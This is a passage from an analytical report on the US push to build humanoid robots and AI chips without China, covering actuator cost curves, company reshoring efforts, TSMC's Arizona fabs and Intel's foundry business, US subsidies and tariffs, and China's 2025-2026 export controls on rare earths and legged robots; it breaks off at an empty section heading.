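The Chinese price will probably also keep falling. tech360.tv's *China Humanoid Robot Sales Forecast Doubles Amid Falling Production Costs* describes costs that are still coming down. Morgan Stanley forecasts 50,000 shipments in China in 2026 and 446,000 in 2030, according to China Money Network. With steady growth between those years, Chinese makers would have built about a million humanoids by the end of 2030, some 75 times as many as they shipped in 2025, or a little over six doublings. At the same 15% reduction per doubling, the Chinese actuator set would fall from $22,000 to about $8,000.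 An American producer would then need about twelve doublings to match that price, and the company that has built 150 robots would have to build about 700,000.

If both sides learn at the same rate, the ratio between their costs narrows only when American cumulative output grows by a larger factor than Chinese cumulative output. Small producers can manage this for a while, since going from 150 robots to 1,500 is much easier than going from 15,000 to 150,000. The gap in dollars shrinks even if the ratio stays the same. After both sides double their cumulative output six times, the American actuators would cost about $22,000 and the Chinese ones about $8,000, and the gap would fall from $36,000 to $14,000. A buyer worried about security or supply might well pay the extra $14,000.

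Chinese growth could also be slower than Morgan Stanley forecast. In November 2026 the bank saw delays in scaling up, according to the German market report *Chinesische Humanoide-Roboter-Aktien im Plus* (2026).

The formula is less reliable for a whole robot than for one new product on one line. A motor maker that has already built millions of motors for cars can double its total output only a few more times, however many robots it supplies. Wages and the price of dysprosium do not fall with experience, so actual costs level off above what the formula predicts. Learning also spreads between countries. American robot makers that buy Chinese actuators benefit from Chinese learning without building actuators themselves, and would lose that benefit if they switched to non-Chinese ones.

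Morgan Stanley expects the cost gap to last for decades. Its *Humanoids* (2025) estimated that a humanoid cost around $200,000 in rich countries in 2024, and forecast a fall to about $150,000 in 2028 and $50,000 in 2050. For poorer countries, where buyers may rely more on Chinese suppliers, the bank thought $15,000 was possible by mid-century. The near-term forecast already looks too high, since 1X has been taking orders at $20,000.

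### What companies have built so far

American humanoid makers rely much more on making their own parts than Chinese makers do (Shen, 2026, *Robot supply strategies split between US in-house tech and Chinese local ecosystem*). According to McKinsey, many companies build their own actuators because nobody sells a suitable one, and they cannot promise enough orders for a supplier to start making one.

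**1X** has gone furthest, making NEO's motors, batteries, structure, transmission, sensors and the tendons that move the robot's limbs and fingers at its factory in Hayward, California. Automated lines there wind the copper coils for the motors. A senior 1X executive told Forbes that making so many parts in the United States had lowered the bill of materials.

Koetsier's *1X Kicks Off Full-Scale Production of Humanoid Robot Neo* reports 10,000 pre-orders in five days, and 1X is building towards capacity for more than 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. But the first robots from the line went to internal testing and research, with customer deliveries due to start during 2026, according to itbehere's *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots*.

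**Figure AI** makes the actuators, hands and batteries for its Figure 03, while outside vendors make individual pieces. It has announced production plans similar in volume to 1X's. Figure AI and Agility each shipped about 150 robots in 2025, according to the Unitree prospectus cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Unitree is a competitor, so its filing is not an ideal source, but the number is consistent with Omdia's count.

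It is less clear how far Figure has moved away from China. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that both Figure and Tesla depend on Chinese suppliers for motion and sensing hardware, according to a summary in Humanoid Guide's *US Lawmakers Target Humanoid Robot Supply Chains*. Both accounts can be right, because a company can design and assemble an actuator in California using a Chinese motor or gear.

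**Tesla**, unlike 1X, relies on Chinese companies for many of its robot's parts, though it designs the actuators and computer itself. Counterpoint reports that Tesla's main suppliers are expanding in China and overseas to support a plan for 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. Production so far is tiny by comparison. According to Live in the Future, no Optimus robot had gone to a commercial customer by the time Tesla reported its first-quarter results in 2026. Musk said then that production in Fremont, California, would begin in late July or August and would at first be "quite slow".

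Tesla's price target for its Optimus robot depends on Chinese parts. Newsio (2025) reports that Morgan Stanley thought in 2025 that Optimus might sell for about $20,000, but only if Tesla reached large volumes, developed the robot faster and used cheap Chinese components. Chinese specialists whom Luna Sun interviewed for *Tesla can't make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* agreed that Tesla would need Chinese components to reach that price, though they have an interest in saying so. Counterpoint's cost estimate of more than $60,000 suggests that Optimus is still far from $20,000 even with Chinese parts.

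Among the established robot makers, Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, has the largest plan. It is aiming for a North American factory that can make 30,000 robots a year, and for more than 25,000 Atlas humanoids in its own plants from 2028, according to Live in the Future. Because Hyundai would buy many of the robots itself, it can commit to the volumes that parts suppliers want, which solves part of the scale problem. Agility already has a factory in Salem, Oregon, but its 150 shipments in 2025 would use little of a factory's capacity.

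Other projects only partly reshore production. Apptronik is building in its home state of Texas, but the contract manufacturer Jabil also makes Apptronik's humanoids in Mexico (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Ars Technica (2026), in *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban*, reports that RoboStore, formerly Unitree's main North American distributor, now plans to produce its own robots on Long Island. *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China* (Lin, 2026) describes Taiwanese companies moving from single parts to complete actuator modules for American customers. This would be supply from an ally rather than reshoring, and it would spare small American firms the cost of their own motor production lines.

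The boldest claim about domestic content comes from Standard Bots, a New York maker of industrial arms, which expects to source its whole supply chain in the United States by 2027. An arm is a much simpler machine than a humanoid, so the company's success would encourage humanoid makers but would not prove that they could do the same.

American output is still small. By Omdia's count, Figure, Agility and Tesla together shipped at most 1,500 humanoids in 2025, and possibly under 500. On the 15% learning curve, that is too few to tell whether costs are falling as fast as the companies need.

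### Is it "nearly impossible"?

The New York Times described building a humanoid without China as "nearly impossible". Forbes replied that several American companies were already doing much of it, citing 1X's motor lines and Figure's batteries. The two disagree less than their headlines suggest. According to Humanoid Guide's summary of the Forbes article, Forbes accepts that materials and some components may still come from abroad, and that magnets remain a bottleneck. The Times returned to the subject in August 2026 with a milder headline, *America Wants to Make Its Own Humanoid Robots. That Won't Be Easy* (2026).

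Much of the disagreement is about what counts as building a robot without China. Several companies already do final assembly in the United States. Making most of a joint without Chinese parts also looks possible, though at a higher cost, because Japanese, German and American companies supply gears, bearings and encoders. The Times has a stronger case if the robot must contain no Chinese material at any stage, because an American motor factory still needs magnets.

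For magnets, availability is a much bigger problem than cost. Assuming a humanoid uses 4 kg of magnets at $100 a kilogram, non-Chinese magnets at five times the price would add $1,600 to the cost of its parts, far less than the $36,000 gap in actuators. A robot maker could easily afford that if it could find the magnets. Forbes lists several possible sources besides MP Materials. Niron Magnetics is developing magnets without rare earths, and Evolution Metals & Technologies plans to make 10,000 tonnes a year, largely from recycled material. A robot maker cannot count on these plans for next year's production.

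The other disagreement is over whether vertical integration can make an American robot cheap. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, told Koetsier that humanoids are "a manufacturing problem", though people mistake them for a robotics problem. Koetsier compares the company's approach to Tesla's with battery cells and SpaceX's with rocket engines, where high volumes proved the sceptics wrong. McKinsey is more doubtful, because a company that makes everything itself also carries all the factory overhead. At 100,000 robots a year that overhead is modest, but at a few hundred it could bankrupt the company. Tesla and SpaceX also survived in industries where many other firms failed, so their success shows that the strategy can work but not how often it does.

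Andrew Kang, who runs the investment company RoboStrategy, told Semafor that the new US rule's limits were "almost impossible to solve for in the short term". The research firm IDC estimates that the curbs could reduce US humanoid revenue by 58% as companies lose access to China (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). Those lost sales would also make American companies slower to gain the production experience that lowers costs, unless their customers switched to domestic robots quickly enough to make up for them.

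The Times's claim is therefore close to correct for a fully China-free humanoid at a competitive price in 2026, but too strong as a claim about the next several years. The best evidence would come from 1X. If it delivers tens of thousands of NEOs at $20,000, at a profit and with few Chinese parts, Morgan Stanley's $130,000 figure will have been a poor guide to what American companies can do. If deliveries stay in the hundreds or the price rises sharply, the sceptics will have the better case.

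## AI chips and servers: where they are made and what reshoring has changed

The most important suppliers of AI hardware are in countries friendly to the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that sits beside these chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Section 232 Investigations Prompt Trade Negotiation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites a Commerce Department finding that imports meet 90% of American demand for chips of all kinds.

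AI hardware depends on China for some materials and cheaper parts. China produces almost all of the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium. AI processors are made mainly of silicon, so a shortage of either metal would first affect other components, such as gallium power chips and optical fibre containing germanium. China also has roughly a third of the world's capacity for making older kinds of chip, which control parts such as power supplies and fans, and it makes more than half of all printed circuit boards. A data centre needs all of these parts, but most of them are also made in Taiwan, Japan, South Korea or South-East Asia. Except for gallium, this dependence on China is more like that for robot bearings than for robot magnets.

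Taiwan wants to keep supplying its American customers, but an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop its factories. China is the country most likely to cause a blockade or a war. In July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto, where TSMC has its Japanese fab (chip factory). Production there is back to normal, but TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Profit Soars 663% YoY in 1H26* (2026) reports that lost wafers and recalibration could reduce the plant's third-quarter results. A long stoppage in Taiwan would be far worse because customers could not quickly go elsewhere. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that adopting a new chipmaking technology and reaching volume production takes about five years.

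### The steps in making an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications that AI models require. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design most accelerators and send the finished designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies.

The foundry starts with a silicon wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or add it. The foundry repeats these steps for dozens of layers, which takes about three months. Most of this work happens in Taiwan, but Nvidia presented the first Blackwell chip wafer made in Arizona in October 2025. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips need a 3-nanometre process, which TSMC does not yet run in Arizona.

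Memory makers stack thin memory chips and connect them with vertical wires so that data can reach the processor fast enough. Almost none of this high-bandwidth memory is made in the United States. Micron is an American company but has made its stacks mainly in Asia. SK Hynix has planned a plant in Indiana for 2028.

Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory on a single base with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this in Taiwan, and Wei told analysts in July that its packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The packaging company Amkor is building another plant nearby, which it expected to open in 2028. Until one of them is running, a TSMC-made AI processor from Arizona will generally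 have to cross the Pacific for packaging and come back.

The last step is server assembly, in which workers mount the accelerators on circuit boards and add processors, power supplies, cooling and network cables. Taiwanese companies do most of this, largely in Taiwan and Mexico. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn would assemble its AI systems in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, and expected both plants to reach volume production within 12 to 15 months. Server assembly is much quicker to move than chipmaking because it needs a large building, power and trained workers, but no secret process. Moving it also adds less security, because a Texas plant still needs accelerators from Taiwan and many of the cheaper parts in a server come from China.

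### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion project and now plans to spend $265 billion there. President Trump gave the total as $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December 2026, but GeekRadar reports that TSMC corrected the figure the same week. The plan covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, and one fab is in production. Process names such as N4 label generations of technology and are not measurements. Smaller numbers are newer.

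| Arizona fab | Process | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Installing equipment, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027, with volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm class or newer | Site preparation began by July 2026 |
| Fifth | 2 nm class or newer | Construction began on 4 December 2026, with no public production date |

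*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment date for the third fab and the state of the fourth. The date for the second fab comes from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, where Wei described it as slightly earlier than planned.

TSMC's first Arizona fab works well. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the fab's yield, the share of chips that work, is comparable to Taiwan's. The city is not a neutral source, but profits also suggest that the fab works well. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$36.1 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, according to TrendForce. TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Overseas Plants in US and Japan Report H1 Profits* converts this to about $1.1 billion, or 2.4% of TSMC's net profit. The subsidiary's profit fell by 8% between the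 first and second quarters, and analysts expect more pressure as TSMC writes down the cost of additional fabs.

Apple says the Phoenix fab will make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. An iPhone or iPad can contain several chips, however, and Apple has not said what share of its supply comes from Phoenix. AMD has also validated server processors made there. Neither company's announcement gives the number of AI accelerators made in Arizona, which would better show how far the United States has reduced its dependence on Taiwan.

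TSMC does not publish the cost of an Arizona wafer, but its margins allow a rough estimate. On the October call, TSMC said it expected the start-up of overseas fabs to take nearly 2 percentage points off its 2026 gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs. Its overall margin is about 66%, so without those fabs it would be about 68%, with costs of 32 cents per dollar of sales. If the new overseas fabs bring in 10% of sales, their margin must be about 48% and their costs 52 cents per dollar, around 60% higher than at TSMC's other fabs. If they bring in 20%, their costs are 42 cents, or about 30% higher.

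Both sales shares are assumptions, and the result includes start-up expenses that should shrink as each fab fills up. But *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, reports that TSMC's prices vary by where production takes place. If customers pay more for Arizona wafers, the margins understate the true cost gap. TSMC expects the total reduction in its margin to grow to 3 or 4 percentage points over the next few years as more American fabs start up.

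Even a 60% premium for making wafers in Arizona matters little for AI chips. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan and yields 50 good processor chips, or $400 per chip. An accelerator with two of these chips would cost $480 more to make in Arizona, which is under 2% of a $30,000 selling price. An AI company that is short of chips would probably pay that readily.

Arizona is years behind Taiwan in technology. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process, N2, in Taiwan in late 2025 and plans to start on the next generation, A14, in 2028, while the third Arizona fab may not make N2 chips until 2030. Taiwan is also expanding faster. TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years, against five or six abroad. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's January 2026 call, reports that managers expect a significant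 share of 2-nanometre capacity to be in the United States, with Taiwan as the main base. If Taiwan's factories stopped in 2027, Arizona could keep some customers supplied with older designs but could not replace Taiwan's output.

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona has no firm timetable. Wei told analysts in July that the schedule for the latest $100 billion would depend on the market. TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. If a third of that went to Arizona each year, the whole plan would take about 13 years, though the budget is rising quickly. TSMC is also considering a site in Texas and is in talks to use capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs it.

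### Intel as the domestic alternative

Intel is the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge processors. It uses its newest process, 18A, in Arizona, but so far it has mostly made chips for itself. It is therefore not yet clear whether Intel could stand in for TSMC, because a foundry has to make other companies' designs work as well as its own.

The first signs of outside demand for Intel's 18A process came in 2026. In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had signed its first external 18A customer (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The unnamed customer will use an improved version called 18A-P, which has been in risk production since June, meaning that Intel makes small batches to prove that the process works. The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already announced in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel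 has not explained why that deal did not count as the first. The volume and production date of the unnamed customer's order are also undisclosed (Park, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보*).

Intel may be able to help sooner with packaging. Its EMIB technology connects chips through small silicon bridges set into the package. Microsoft agreed in November to use it, and is the first company to disclose doing so for chips of its own design, according to Park. Wei told analysts he welcomed packaging alternatives like this one because TSMC's packaging shortage was limiting its wafer sales.

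In the second quarter of 2026, Intel's foundry division had sales of $5.8 billion and a loss of $2.1 billion, which brought its losses since the start of 2024 to $28 billion, according to LaPedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*. The loss narrowed to $1.9 billion in the third quarter, partly because Intel cut manufacturing costs, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*, recounts that Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. By December it was planning to spend more on new capacity, and some customers were considering buying shares in Intel to secure a supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*. Such investments would be much better evidence of confidence in Intel than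 a contract with an unnamed customer.

### What the policies achieved

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories and created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of building and equipping them. TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion towards its first three Arizona fabs, about a tenth of their planned cost of $65 billion. The tax credit could be worth up to $16 billion on the same plan, so it probably mattered more than the grant. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab less than four weeks before that deadline, which may have influenced the timing.

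TSMC committed to Arizona in 2020, two years before the CHIPS Act, so the act did not bring it there. But the company planned only one fab then and three by 2024, and a subsidy of up to a third of the cost must have made the larger plan easier to justify. There is good evidence that the subsidies helped produce a working, profitable fab, but they created few permanent jobs. TSMC expects the first three fabs to employ 6,000 people directly, or about $11 million of investment per job.

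The federal government became Intel's largest shareholder in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% for $8.9 billion, according to Parameter's *Intel INTC stock chipmaker rallies after beating Q3 earnings estimates*. Little of this was new support, because the money came from grants that Washington had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel received the cash sooner, and the Commerce Department dropped its earlier construction milestones. The $8.9 billion covers only about four quarters of Intel's foundry losses at the 2026 rate. Nvidia also invested $5 billion, and the two investments probably gave Intel time to finish its 18A process and look for customers. But the stake is a weaker way to get factories built than a grant paid only as Intel met its targets.

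Tariffs have worked mostly as a threat. President Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026 imposed a 25% duty under Section 232, but only on chips in two narrow bands, which Morgan Lewis sets out:

- total processing performance between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second
- total processing performance between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second

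Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 and falls in the first band. AMD's MI325X falls in the second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips score too high for either band, and the small computers inside robots score far too low.

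The proclamation also exempts chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, government and industrial uses, including factory robotics. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. The US government had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, and the tariff collects that share. The tariff gives American buyers of AI chips almost no reason to switch to a domestic factory.

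The proclamation also aimed to start negotiations, with a second phase of broader tariffs to follow if they failed. Taiwanese companies that build American capacity can now import set quantities of chips free of Section 232 duties. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January trade deal with Taiwan for TSMC's July pledge, while TSMC attributed it to strong demand from American customers. Both explanations are plausible, since the deal made American fabs more attractive and the AI boom made new fabs necessary regardless of location. The tariff threat has cost the government less than the subsidies, but so far it has produced pledges and building sites, and the only TSMC fab making chips in Arizona dates from 2020.

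### What chips suggest about robots

The United States regained advanced chipmaking by persuading TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker, to build factories there. It could attract foreign makers of some robot parts in the same way. Harmonic Drive Systems already makes gears in Massachusetts, and German and Japanese makers of bearings and screws could follow. But the leading makers of magnets and cheap actuators are Chinese. The US government does not want to depend on them, and the Chinese government could stop them from taking their technology abroad. American companies would have to learn much of that work themselves or with allied firms that are also behind.

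Production lines for robot parts cost far less than chip fabs. If a line for one kind of part costs $20 million, fifty lines would cost $1 billion, or 0.4% of TSMC's Arizona plan. Most would also take much less than five years to set up. A grant can pay for the machines, but suppliers also need enough orders to keep them running. TSMC can spend billions on a fab because Apple, Nvidia and AMD already want more chips than it can make. American humanoid makers still build too few robots to create comparable demand for roller screws or encoders.

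Domestic production also raises the price of a robot much more than the price of an AI accelerator. The extra cost of making a chip in Arizona is small relative to the accelerator's price, while Morgan Stanley estimates that non-Chinese actuators alone add $36,000 to a humanoid. Most American robot makers also lack the wide profit margins that let TSMC and its customers absorb higher costs.

In chips, the government had only a few companies to deal with and could attach conditions to each agreement. A robot programme would have to cover dozens of small suppliers, and a single missing part could stop production. A missing step can hold up chip production too, since TSMC's fab in Arizona was in production well before the company began building a packaging plant beside it. American robot companies usually work in the reverse order, starting with final assembly, which is the easiest step to move,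 and leaving the magnets and precision parts until later.

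## China's export controls on robots, parts and rare earths

China already requires export licences for the most heat-resistant magnets used in robot joints. From 29 December 2026 it will also require licences for some robots, joints and software. Exporters must apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which can approve, delay or refuse the sale. The magnet rules matter much more than the new robot rules to anyone building humanoids outside China, although the robot rules have had more attention.

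### The magnet rules of 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Washington, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in robot magnets, are not among the seven. A neodymium magnet without dysprosium or terbium therefore needs no licence, but it may not suit a robot's hip or knee motor that runs hot.

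According to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*, Elon Musk complained that month that the block on magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and Tesla had to apply for a licence. Musk told investors that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go into weapons.

Tesla needed few magnets for Optimus and China had plenty to sell, but Tesla lacked permission to buy them. If a humanoid uses 4 kg of magnets, the several hundred prototypes that Tesla has built would need a tonne or two, while China exports tens of thousands of tonnes a year. It is unclear how many fewer robots Tesla built because of the delay. Tesla had no outside customers waiting for Optimus, so it probably lost development time rather than sales, unlike the carmakers that had to stop production lines. China has since granted licences to some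 companies.

China's October 2025 rules extended the controls to five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), some equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, and some battery, graphite and industrial diamond products. They also covered certain goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths or Chinese technology. A Japanese factory that used Chinese dysprosium would have needed Beijing's permission to sell its magnets to an American robot maker, even if the Chinese material made up only 0.1% of a magnet's value.

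That would have undercut allied supply until friendly countries had their own dysprosium, and the equipment controls would have made it harder for them to produce it. China suspended the package in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea and before the 0.1% rule took effect.

### What applies in December 2026

The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, the commerce ministry extended it by two months as part of a wider pause in trade measures while the two governments negotiate, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices that the extension covers, which do not include the April 2025 rules. Exporters still need a licence for each sale of the original seven elements, according to Global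 Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

A similar pause covers gallium, germanium and antimony. In a 2024 notice, China barred their sale to the United States in principle, then suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), a Xinhua report. The notice also bars exports of all dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. China has never suspended that part, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

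| Chinese rule | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths and magnets containing them, to any country | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing equipment and know-how, some foreign-made goods | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 2024, civilian part | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
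| 2024, military part | All dual-use items to American military users or for military use | In force |
| Announcement No. 63 | Some legged robots, their joints, and software and know-how for all legged robots | Takes effect on 29 December 2026 |

A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the November extension on gallium and the other metals showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift calls the rare-earth extension a reminder that China decides whether the controls apply. Both can be right, but the truce has not changed the controls on dysprosium and terbium, the two controlled elements a robot maker is most likely to need.

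### Announcement No. 63

China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 63 on 30 November 2026. It adds legged robots to China's list of dual-use items and defines them as mobile robots that move on one or more legs. It sets separate limits for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels on the ends of their legs. A robot needs an export licence if it meets any one of the seven limits.

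| Feature | Robots on feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more with battery, or 65 kg without | The same |
| Stable operation | At 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite link | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
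| Highest climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

Some of these limits are ambiguous. The Chinese text gives weight "under rated load" without making clear whether the load itself counts. It also does not define "radio set". If the term included ordinary Wi-Fi, nearly every modern legged robot would need a licence and the other six limits would be pointless, so the ministry presumably means the longer-range radios that soldiers and rescue crews use.

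Robots that move only on wheels are outside the rules because they have no legs. These include humanoids on wheeled bases, such as AgiBot's G2, and ordinary warehouse robots.

Some press summaries miss a note to the hardware limits. One-legged and two-legged robots do not need a licence, whatever their weight or speed, unless they can be joined into a machine that needs one. A 90 kg humanoid that ran at 25 km/h would be exempt. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg headline that suggests the opposite. Modern Robotics & A.I. correctly says that small humanoids such as Unitree's R1 are exempt, but wrongly attributes this to their low weight. Stan reports the exclusion correctly, and Associated Press' *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) notes that finished two-legged humanoids appear to be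 broadly exempt.

The rule on joints covers only "integrated joints", meaning complete actuators, that are specially designed for one of the controlled robots. The joint must produce more than 200 newton-metres (N·m) of torque, or turning force, and more than 100 N·m per kilogram of its own weight. A joint that produces 240 N·m, for example, is covered only if it weighs less than 2.4 kg. Motors, gears and roller screws sold separately are not covered by this rule.

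Software and know-how are treated much more broadly, because those rules apply to all types of legged robot, and a two-legged humanoid is a legged robot under the announcement's definition. The software list has four entries:

- robot operating systems
- simulation systems
- platforms that link robots to cloud computers
- systems for collecting data and training AI models

The know-how list has ten entries, including robot arms, dexterous hands, compliant joints, sensors, navigation and groups of robots working together. Motion-control know-how for basic research is exempt, but the other nine entries and software have no such exemption.

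### A humanoid, a robot dog and a joint

The R1 weighs under 30 kg and walks on two legs, so a Chinese dealer can ship one to a university in Ohio without a licence. UBTech, which makes much larger humanoids, said on 1 December that it expected no direct effect on its business. The treatment of software is less certain. The ministry probably won't treat the control software installed on each robot as a separate export. If it did, the exclusion for two-legged robots would have little effect, because a humanoid cannot walk without that software. But a developer kit, simulator or training system sent to the same university later looks much more like a controlled export.

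Chinese humanoid makers increasingly sell more than robots. Unitree, AgiBot and LimX Dynamics are also expanding abroad through open developer platforms, software licences and joint research, according to *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (Yi, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Export controls could therefore cut off updates for robots that a foreign laboratory already owns, if it relies on a Chinese company's tools.

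The hardware rule mainly concerns heavy quadrupeds. Unitree's B2, which companies use to inspect power lines and industrial plants, weighs about 60 kg with its battery, which is below the weight limit. But Unitree advertises a top speed of over 6 metres a second (about 22 km/h), which is enough on its own to require a licence. Lü (2026), in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱*, also identifies the B2 as likely to need one, though this depends on the configuration and the ministry's decision.

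Once legged robots are on China's dual-use list, the standing ban on exports to American military users automatically applies to them. A German power company could probably still buy a B2 after a wait, but the US Army could not ordinarily get a licence. Japan's armed forces are in a similar position. Jiang, Xiong and Shi (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, report in *中国出口管制的常态化演进* that in January 2026 China banned all dual-use exports to Japanese military users and to anyone else whose purchase would strengthen Japan's military.

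A Chinese supplier that designs a knee joint for the American humanoid Optimus needs no licence under the announcement, however powerful the joint is, because Optimus has two legs and is not a controlled robot. However, Ars Technica called the control on integrated joints the biggest warning sign for US companies, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

A manufacturer might use the same powerful joint in a heavy quadruped and a humanoid, and it is unclear from the announcement whether such a joint counts as specially designed for the quadruped. If an uncontrolled product comes close to the limits, the exporter must also list its specifications on the customs form. Customs officers can hold the shipment while they check a declaration they doubt, so even an exempt joint could arrive late.

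The third complication is that the know-how list includes compliant joints for legged robots. Some of Tesla's Chinese suppliers are expanding overseas. A supplier could ship a finished joint from China without a licence, but it might need one to send the design and its engineers' knowledge to a new factory in another country. An American company that wanted a Chinese partner to build joints in the United States would face the same obstacle.

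China's April 2025 export rules list magnets and the materials used to make them, but not motors that already contain them. An American company can therefore import a complete Chinese robot joint more easily than the dysprosium magnets it would need to make one itself. Together, China's rules favour buying finished parts from China over reshoring their production.

### Security, retaliation or keeping a lead

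Beijing says it is controlling the listed items because they have clear military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. According to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson also said that the controls follow common international practice and serve non-proliferation. The spokesperson said China had notified its partners in export-control talks in advance and would approve applications that met the requirements.

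The hardware limits mostly fit the security explanation. An army would want a robot that can work in deep cold, use a satellite link, travel 15 km and climb over rubble. Rui Ma, a China technology analyst quoted by the Associated Press, also thinks Beijing wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries. Security is a weaker explanation for the lists of software and know-how. The use of robots for spying and bomb disposal does not obviously explain why every system that trains a walking robot, even a toy one, would need a licence. Protecting the Chinese industry's technical lead would better explain those lists, although the ministry has not given that as a reason.

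The main evidence that Announcement No. 63 was retaliation is its timing. The United States barred new foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds in July 2026, and in October President Trump declared imports of foreign factory robots a security threat. Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the July ban by promising necessary steps to protect Chinese firms. Ars Technica wrote that Announcement No. 63 "may be a response", but neither it nor CNBC quoted a Chinese official saying that it was.

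China usually says when a measure is retaliation. Jiang, Xiong and Ye (2026), also of Han Kun, wrote in *准入式贸易管控* in August that the ministry had already taken a series of reciprocal countermeasures against the American equipment ban and related steps. Announcement No. 63 is not labeled as a countermeasure, and it applies to buyers in every country. It also came within a month of two decisions to extend pauses in other controls, which would be an odd time to escalate.

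The strongest evidence against retaliation is that the hardware rule omits joints for humanoids. American companies buy these joints from China, and a ministry trying to hurt those companies would have listed them. The US measures may have influenced when China acted, but they do not explain the choice of items very well. The announcement could still serve as a warning, because some robot joints are now on the control list and the ministry could extend the entry to humanoids by removing one condition.

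### How a licence creates leverage

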